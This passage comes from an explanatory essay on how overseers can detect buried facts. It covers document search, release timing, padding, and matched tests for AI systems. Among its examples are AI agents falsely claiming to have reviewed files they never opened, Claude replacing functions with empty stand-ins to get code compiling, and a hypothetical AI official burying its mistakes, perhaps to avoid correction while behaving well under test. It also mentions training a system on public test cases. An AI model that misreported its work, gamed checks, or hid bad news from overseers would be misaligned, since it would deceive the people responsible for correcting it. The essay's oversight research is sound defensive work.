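Sumner might well pass an audit of the Bun translation without having read every line, because the new code follows the structure of the old. This is an advantage of the proposal, since a person can understand the design of a program too long for anyone to read. But a team could also pass without knowing about one bad line, so the audits, like other random checks, are poorly suited to finding a particular hidden fact.

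Nobody has tried them yet. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may depend on the company for money or access, and that companies racing their rivals will be tempted to weaken the rules. Staff might also cram for the meeting, though the short notice should limit how much they can learn.

### Whether models obscure unwelcome facts

The errors in these studies were either ordinary mistakes or planted by researchers. Overseers would have a harder job if AI models tended to obscure unwelcome facts.

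In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested service agents that wrote private notes before replying to a customer. In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order, but the shop could cancel only whole orders. An agent without private notes explained this, and the customer decided not to cancel. An agent that had to write a note before replying asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule, and the customer agreed.

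This case shows that an agent can reason privately about a request and still leave out something the customer needs to know before deciding. It doesn't show an agent writing down a fact and then withholding it, because the agent's note recorded what the customer wanted but not the rule.

Across five models, having agents write private notes improved their results on some kinds of task and worsened them on others. Instructing the agents to tell customers what they needed to know reduced the harm. This suggests the agents were bad at noticing what customers didn't know and weren't trying to hide information from them.

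In 2025, researchers asked language models to greenwash companies' climate disclosures, or make them sound greener than the facts justify. The models replaced useful facts with filler. A company that wants a vague and flattering report can therefore get one with little effort.

Neither finding shows a model choosing to conceal facts. The service agents showed no sign of leaving out a rule on purpose, and the researchers had asked the other models to pad the climate disclosures.

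When Sumner told Claude to get the Bun translation to compile, it replaced some functions with empty stand-ins and wrote suspiciously long comments, which nobody had asked for, to justify its workarounds. Sumner then told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. The long comments made the bad code easier to find, so this wasn't a case of burying information either.

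Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports concealed failures. Such concealment is more serious, but it is closer to lying or withholding information than to burying it. An overseer can expose it by comparing the report with the log, if the overseer has time to read the log.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An overseer who can't check an AI's answer could use *AI debate*, in which two models argue for and against the answer before a human judge. The models narrow their disagreement to a single step simple enough for the judge to check.

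In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious difficulty with this idea, called the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that the opponent knows is flawed, even though nobody can efficiently find the flaw.

Suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it. The debater sorts all the other possible divisors into a million ranges and claims that no range contains an actual divisor. An honest opponent runs a quick mathematical test, which the judge can't follow, and learns that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the million claims must be false. But the opponent can't tell the judge which one, because there is no publicly known fast way to find the divisor on an ordinary computer.

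This is worse than ordinary burying because even the dishonest debater in the prime-number debate doesn't know which claim is false. The transport ministry knows that the fan test is on page 412, so a whistleblower could point to it.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer in 2025, called *prover-estimator debate*:

1. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims.
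2. The other model, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The two models repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. In the example, it can assign each range a 99.9999% probability of containing no divisor, which is consistent with one of the million claims being false. The prover would have to pick out ranges where this estimate is badly wrong, and it can't, because it can't locate the divisor either.

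The result assumes *stability*, which means that the conclusion of a good argument must not change when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. The argument about the prime number isn't stable, since a one-in-a-million doubt about each range is enough to ruin it. Even a prover whose claim is true has to find a stable argument instead. It is unclear how many important truths have a stable argument that a model could find.

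The proposal also assumes that the two models have comparable computing power, that training teaches them to play well, and that the human judge gets the simplest claims right. The last assumption may not hold, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of the silent defects in very short programs. A debate also can't begin until someone asks a question. It might help a parliamentary committee decide whether the tunnel's fans work, but only if the committee thought to ask about them.

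### An AI official that publishes 10,000 pages a night

In a hypothetical city, an AI system is in charge of routine permits and benefits. Every night it publishes 10,000 pages of accurate records explaining its decisions. Reading them at a minute a page would take 167 hours, so the city would need more than 20 people reading all day to keep up. One day the system wrongly stops the housing payments of 40 families, and it reports this on page 6,212 of that night's records.

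The index partly determines whether the official has hidden its mistake. If the index lists every decision by type, result and number of people affected, a reporter can look up stopped payments and find the families within minutes. If it lists new permits under their ordinary names but stopped payments under "schedule adjustments", the reporter will probably miss them.

A one-page summary could help more if it always covers the ten decisions that did people the most harm, because it will then include the families. If the official instead chooses the ten "most notable" decisions, the summary may leave the families out and cover something like a new playground. That summary might be worse than none, since a tidy display can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

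Suppose the official writes two pages about most decisions but 60 about each mistake. Mistakes often take longer to explain, but the extra pages look like padding. The city could compare these reports with reports on equally complicated decisions that turned out well. If those are also 60 pages long, the length reflects the decision's complexity. If they are only two pages long, the official is making bad news harder to read.

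The city could judge the official by whether the form and timing of its records change when the news is bad. Unlike the three-condition definition of concealment, this test doesn't require the city to decide whether an AI system can have a motive. Like the ministry's scheduling software, the official might bury mistakes only because doing so draws fewer complaints, but the 40 families would be no better off. The city can also test an AI official more easily than a minister, by giving it the same case twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one.

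However, an official could pass this test and still leave everyone uninformed by publishing 10,000 pages in the same format every night, with no index or summary, much like a ministry whose review runs to 600 pages every year. The city would need a second standard, such as whether someone can find the day's most harmful decision within an hour.

Some changes in form and timing are desirable. An AI official that discovers it has stopped 40 families' payments should announce this on the city's front page at once rather than wait for the nightly release. The test should therefore count only changes that make bad news harder to notice.

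Intent still affects what the city should do next. If the official buries its mistakes because of a badly chosen training goal, new instructions or retraining may be enough. If it buries them to avoid correction, it might behave well whenever it recognises a test, so the city shouldn't leave it in charge of housing payments just because it has passed one. But the city can make it fix the index before anyone knows which is true.

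## How these tactics can be detected

A parliamentary committee that suspects the transport ministry of hiding something has to find the hidden fact, and it may also want to show that the ministry tried to hide it. The committee needs only one document to find the failed fan test, but it usually needs many to show intent, because it has to compare how the ministry releases bad news with how it releases good news.

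Finding hidden information and showing that it was hidden on purpose are separate tasks, and the committee can succeed at one but not the other. It might find the fan test on page 412 but never learn why it was there, or show that the ministry saves bad news for holidays without knowing what is in the latest release.

### Finding ten pages in a million

*Recall* and *precision* measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it flags that are relevant.

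Suppose a ministry hands over a million pages, of which ten matter. An AI tool finds nine of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other pages.

| | Pages that matter | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 990,000 |

The tool misses only one important page, but its precision is about 0.09%, which means more than 1,100 false alarms for each important page it finds. Even so, at a minute a page, one person could check the flagged pages in 167 hours, or about a month, while checking all one million pages would take more than eight years.

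The tool raises so many false alarms because so few of the pages are important. If 100,000 of the million pages mattered, the same tool would find 90,000 of them and raise only 9,000 false alarms, so its precision would be 91%.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, to classify what 9,821 annual reports of British companies said about AI. They checked the model against 474 passages that a person had labelled, and it found between 91% and 97% of the examples in every category that had any. None of the 474 passages described harm that AI had already caused, but the model put 40 of them in that category. Jaworski and Sutton then reviewed every passage in the collection that the model had labelled as harm, and were left with seven reports.

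The recall figures cover only passages containing a word from a list of AI terms, because the model read no others. Nobody knows how many relevant passages used other words.

Running a second tool on the flagged pages can reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and eight of the ten important pages would remain. But two language models often make mistakes on the same pages, so the gain would probably be smaller.

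### Ranking, sampling and planted items

Most search tools score each page, so the committee can start with the highest-scoring ones. If the nine relevant pages are among the top 500, someone can reach them in about a day.

In *continuous active learning*, a reader marks each document as relevant or irrelevant, and a program uses each answer to re-rank the unread ones. The reader can stop when relevant documents rarely turn up. This works well for thousands of emails about the same product. It helps less when the target is a single document, such as one fan test, because the program has no relevant example to learn from until somebody finds it.

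The committee also needs to know what the tool missed, so it might read a random sample of the discarded pages. The sample is unlikely to include any one particular page. If a sample of 1,000 contains nothing important, the committee can be 95% confident that less than 0.3% of the discarded pages are important, but that could still be nearly 3,000 pages.

Sampling is better for correcting a total. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) estimated how many of 26,279 passages about AI in American company filings described AI that the company was already using. A language model classified them all, and human checks of 1,000 passages were enough to correct the estimate without identifying the model's errors in the other 25,279.

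When the facts sought are rare, the committee can test the search tool by adding invented ones, for example 50 inspection failures, to a copy of the ministry's files. If the tool finds 45 of them, its estimated recall is about 90%, and its true recall for items like these is probably between 78% and 97%.

The result of a test with planted facts applies only to facts that resemble them. Karasan tested a keyword search by inserting sentences that contained the keywords, and acknowledged that this couldn't show how much relevant text the keywords missed. A committee that plants reports headed "smoke fan failure" will likewise learn little about its chances of finding a report that calls such failures "airflow variances". It would do better to plant facts that ministries have buried before, or ask a former official to disguise the planted ones.

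### When people disagree about what is relevant

Recall depends on someone's judgment of which documents are relevant, and people disagree a lot about this. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) re-examined a law firm's test of search tools on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid industry records. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 as relevant.

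A generative AI tool found 88% of those 73, with a precision of 29%. The firm compared it with an older machine-learning tool, counting that tool's results only if junior lawyers also approved them. The older tool and the lawyers together found 64%, with a precision of 39%.

Most of the AI tool's apparent advantage in finding relevant documents was due to the lawyers' decisions to reject 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Without those decisions, the older tool's recall was 97%. When Cormack and Grossman applied them to the AI tool as well, its recall fell to about 60%. A committee whose staff check every flagged page could therefore lose more relevant pages during that check than the software missed.

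The older tool's 97% recall is less impressive because it flagged 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and a tool can reach perfect recall without saving any work by flagging everything. Cormack and Grossman also tested their own decade-old method, which learned from 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions and did about as well as the AI tool.

Even one person's judgments can be inconsistent. In earlier research, a state archivist judged the same documents twice, and the documents marked both times made up only 60% to 81% of those marked at least once.

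The AI tool wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant documents in the sample. At that rate it would raise about 170,000 false alarms in a million pages, far more than in the example above. But the lawyers' request was broad, and narrower searches can do much better. In a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, of which typically fewer than 1% were relevant, precision (the share of flagged emails that were relevant) ranged from 67% to 88%.

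### What current models find in long documents

The simplest test of a model's reading is to plant one odd sentence in a long text and ask about it. *SCOUT* (2026) describes leading models as nearly perfect at this. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that their scores on RULER, a standard set of long-document tests, are now so high that it can hardly separate them. A committee that knows to ask whether the smoke fans passed can therefore expect a good answer, as long as the document fits into the model. The largest inputs are about a million tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 2,500 pages, so the ministry's 40,000 files would have to go in piece by piece.

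Models do worse when a document states a fact indirectly or spreads it over several places. *SCOUT* cites one test in which accuracy dropped sharply beyond 100,000 tokens if the key information was only implied, and a 2025 test in which models failed to combine evidence from across a document. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several models did well on the basic tasks, but all got much worse as the tasks became harder. Leading models also still make mistakes on OOLONG, a test of combining many facts from a long text. A committee that asked a model how many of the year's inspections had failed would face the same difficulty, because the model would have to classify every inspection correctly.

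*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to finding a buried fact. It gives models 700 memos containing 2,500 statements, and 15 of the memos contradict what the others establish. No memo looks wrong by itself. A committee faces a similar problem if a report's summary says the tunnel's ventilation works but a table on page 412 implies that it doesn't.

When GPT-5.6 Sol read all the memos directly, it named exactly the right 15 in 44% of attempts. When it could keep the memos in files and write small programs to compare them, it succeeded every time, at half the cost. A different set of file tools reduced its score to 10%. The tools that worked perfectly on the memos made it worse at finding the five people out of 160 who met several conditions. The best combination of model and tools averaged 68% across four tasks.

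The scoring was strict, since an answer with 14 of the 15 memos counted as a failure. Newer models may do better. Because the tools differed so much, a committee has good reason to test its own search with planted items instead of relying on a published score.

A model can also miss a fact because it never opened the file. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on those runs were misleading: the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention that it hadn't. In runs with such false claims, agents were also more likely to miss defects the researchers planted.

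If an agent reports that it found nothing in 40,000 files, the committee should check the log to see which files it opened. A short script can compare the log with the list of files. This doesn't show how carefully the agent read each file, so the committee can also plant items in the files beforehand and check whether the agent reports them.

### Whether the timing was deliberate

To test whether a ministry times its releases deliberately, a committee can collect several years of the ministry's reports and have someone who can't see the release dates sort them into good and bad news. It can then compare how often each kind came out when few people were likely to notice. The committee should define those times before it looks at the dates. Otherwise it might notice a bad report on the eve of a rail strike, decide that rail strikes count, and end up finding a pattern in almost any set of dates.

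Suppose the ministry releases 30% of its bad news at quiet times, but only 20% of its good news. The committee can learn very little from one release. If it initially saw a 50% chance that the ministry had this habit and a 50% chance that it released 20% of both kinds of news at quiet times, one piece of bad news released at a quiet time would raise the chance of the habit to 60%.

The number of releases of each kind that the committee needs is roughly

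*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. Researchers commonly use both standards. For 30% and 20%, the formula gives

7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

A ministry with 20 failed inspections a year would take more than 14 years to reach 290, and would probably have had several ministers by then. If it released as much as 60% of its bad news at quiet times, the committee could detect the habit much sooner, because it would need only about 20 reports of each kind.

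Researchers can get larger samples by pooling many senders, as the studies of earnings announcements did. But a pattern across a thousand companies doesn't show that any particular company timed its news. If researchers test each sender separately, some will look guilty by chance. At the 5% significance level, two or three out of 100 honest ministries would seem to be hiding bad news.

Bad news can also come out at quiet times for innocent reasons. Engineers may repeat a failed test before anyone announces it, and lawyers may want to read the report. These delays would make bad reports late, but not especially likely to appear just before a holiday. The committee can check for this by comparing the release dates of bad reports with those of good reports that took equally long. If inspections in the summer fail more often, it should also compare reports from the same time of year.

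Another check is whether a ministry's bad news tends to come out just before predictable events, such as a cup final, but not before surprises, such as an earthquake. If it does, as with the executive orders, planning is a more likely explanation than chance, because a ministry can't time a release to precede an event it doesn't foresee. The committee should also look at the hours after surprises, because someone who reacts as Jo Moore did would publish then.

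The most useful record is often the date on which staff finished each report. If a ministry publishes favorable reports after two days and unfavorable ones after eleven, the difference needs an explanation, even if none of them come out on a holiday. An internal email about the reason for a delay could show whether it was deliberate, but overseers usually see such emails only after a leak or a court order.

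### Measuring how much a report is padded

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, proposed a way to measure padding with a language model. The model summarises a document with no fixed length, and *bloat* is the share of the original that disappears:

bloat = (original length − summary length) / original length.

Bloat is the share of a document's length that the model cuts, so a 600-page review cut to 150 pages has a bloat of 0.75. The average bloat was also about 0.75 for the section of American annual reports in which managers discuss the company's results. In a small sample of these sections, the most common reasons for cutting text were repetition and standard legal or corporate phrases.

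Kim and colleagues reported more bloat at companies that had lost money or had lower or less stable profits, and in documents with a more negative tone. After more bloated filings, share prices were more volatile and there were more signs that some investors knew more than others. But Nikolaev withdrew the paper in October 2025, so these results need independent confirmation.

Even if a report is bloated, its writers may not have meant to hide anything. Kim and colleagues recognised that poor results may be harder to explain, so the committee should compare a report on a failure with one on an equally complicated success, such as the opening of a new tunnel.

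Bloat is also a poor guide to where a fact is buried, because anything the model leaves out of the summary counts as padding, which could include the fan test. The committee can find out how likely the model is to omit such a fact by planting a serious failure deep in a copy of the review and checking whether it appears in the summary.

Researchers can also measure how much of a text is specific. Karasan found that passages about AI in the filings of large American companies became 6.3 times as frequent between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI already in use became 3.3 times as frequent, so their share of all AI passages fell from about 26% to 13%. Investors had more facts, but had to read more than twice as much other text about AI to find each one.

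Karasan calls this dilution. The extra text was mostly general or unclear, and companies may have added it because AI was a popular topic. British companies did something similar. Jaworski and Sutton found that 41.2% of the reports published in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% gave what they considered a substantive account of it, with a specific mechanism and concrete measures.

### Comparing this year's report with last year's

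A reader who has last year's report can concentrate on what has changed. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) used four measures of text similarity to detect changes in the quarterly and annual reports of American companies from 1995 to 2014.

Jaccard similarity, one of four measures of how alike two texts are, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If last year's report said "The smoke fans passed all tests" and this year's says "The smoke fans passed most tests", the sentences share five of seven distinct words, so their similarity is 0.71. The other three measures use the frequency of each word, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the amount of text that a word processor's comparison function marks as changed.

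Companies that changed their reports a lot had lower share returns over the following year than companies that changed little, by between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month after adjusting for ordinary risk. Changes to the section on risks predicted returns even better. About 86% of changes were negative in tone.

Investors seem to have missed these changes at first. On average, share prices didn't react when the reports came out. They moved only over the following months, as the news emerged in other ways. The delay was shorter when more investors than usual had downloaded the old and new reports together, presumably to compare them.

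The February 2010 annual report of the medical company Baxter, for example, mentioned recalls 50% more often than the year before, and a warning about possible further charges for its Colleague drug pumps now referred to "substantial" charges. The share price barely moved. About two months later, the *New York Times* reported tighter rules for such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's. The shares fell by more than 20% in two weeks around the time of those articles.

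Cohen and colleagues also report that annual reports had grown to about six times their 1995 length. Earlier research had found that investors downloaded the average report from the SEC's website only 28 times immediately after its release.

None of this shows that Baxter was hiding anything, since it added the warnings itself. The comparison is better for finding facts than for proving intent, because companies also change their reports when they have new lawyers or new rules to follow, or when they are afraid that shareholders will sue them for leaving out bad news.

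A similarity score can also rank harmless changes above serious ones. If this year's report said "Every smoke fan passed its tests", it would mean the same as last year's but have a similarity of only 0.33, while the alarming change from "all" to "most" scored 0.71. Someone still has to read the changes, although they are usually much shorter than the whole report. A committee could spare its researchers this work by requiring the ministry to mark all changes from the previous year.

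### Giving an AI system matched good and bad news

Researchers can give an AI system the same case twice, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one, as the city could with its AI official. They would use a separate session for each version so that the system has no memory of the other.

They could prepare 300 inspection records in two versions that differ only in whether the fans passed. The system would write a report on each one and choose a publication date from a calendar that includes a holiday weekend. The researchers would then compare

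- how long the reports are,
- how far into the report a reader has to go to reach the result, and whether the summary mentions it,
- how often the system picks a date when few people will be watching.

This gives 300 releases of each kind, enough to detect the difference between 30% and 20%. The system could do in an afternoon work that would take the ministry more than 14 years.

Bad news may need a longer report, so the researchers should also run a test in which only the responsibility for the failure changes. In one version the system itself approved the fans that later failed, and in the other a contractor did. If the system consistently places its own mistakes later in the report than the contractor's, the difficulty of explaining the failure can't be the reason, because both reports have to explain the same one.

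As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that compares length, placement and date in this way. The closest research checks whether agents' reports are true. For example, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* compared what agents claimed to have read with what they actually opened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can complete its task and still misdescribe what it saw or made. It also cites a recommendation to tie agents' status reports to records of the commands they ran and the files they changed.

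An agent could pass all of these checks and still bury bad news. If an AI official accurately reports on page 6,212 that it stopped 40 families' housing payments, its report matches the record.

*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) describes another limit of such records. They establish what happened, but not necessarily what the system judged to be true when it wrote its report. A matched test doesn't need to establish this, because it only compares what the system produced in each case.

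The result holds only for the version and instructions that the researchers tested. A ministry might tell the same system to keep its reports positive, which could easily change where failures appear in them. An overseer should therefore test the system with the instructions the ministry uses.

### Writing for machine readers

Senders can learn how overseers search and adapt their documents accordingly. Companies already adapt their filings for investors who read them with software. Automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

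*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and avoided language that algorithms would treat as negative.

Cao and colleagues used two events to test whether machine readers were the cause. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published word lists for measuring the tone of financial documents, and in 2018 a language model called BERT became available. Neither event changed how well any company was doing, so if companies with many machine readers then sounded less negative by these measures, they were probably writing for the software. Cao and colleagues concluded that this explained the decrease.

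Some of this adaptation helps overseers, because a filing that software can process easily is also easier to search. Changes in wording are more worrying, because if the committee's tool gives high scores to pages with words like "failed" and "danger", a ministry that knows this has another reason to write "airflow variances" instead.

AI makes it much easier to adapt to these detection methods. The ministry could run a summarising program on its own review and keep rewording page 412 until the summary no longer mentioned the fans. It could also have a model rephrase every sentence each year, so that a comparison with last year's report marked everything as changed.

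The committee can make this harder by using several tools without announcing which ones. It can also compare the two reports' claims rather than their wording, or read pages at random. Clever wording can't influence which pages the committee picks, though it is still unlikely to pick page 412.

By contrast, a ministry that knows about the timing test can avoid detection only by giving its good news less publicity or its bad news more. If it releases 30% of its bad news and 20% of its good news at quiet times, it could make the two rates equal by moving another 10% of its good news to holiday evenings, but fewer people would then hear about the new stations and punctual trains. Otherwise it has to release more of its bad news when people are watching, which is what the committee wants.

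If the cases in a matched test are public, an AI developer could train its system on them until the good and bad reports look alike, without changing how the system writes about anything else. The overseer should therefore keep some cases secret and regularly make new ones from the system's real work.
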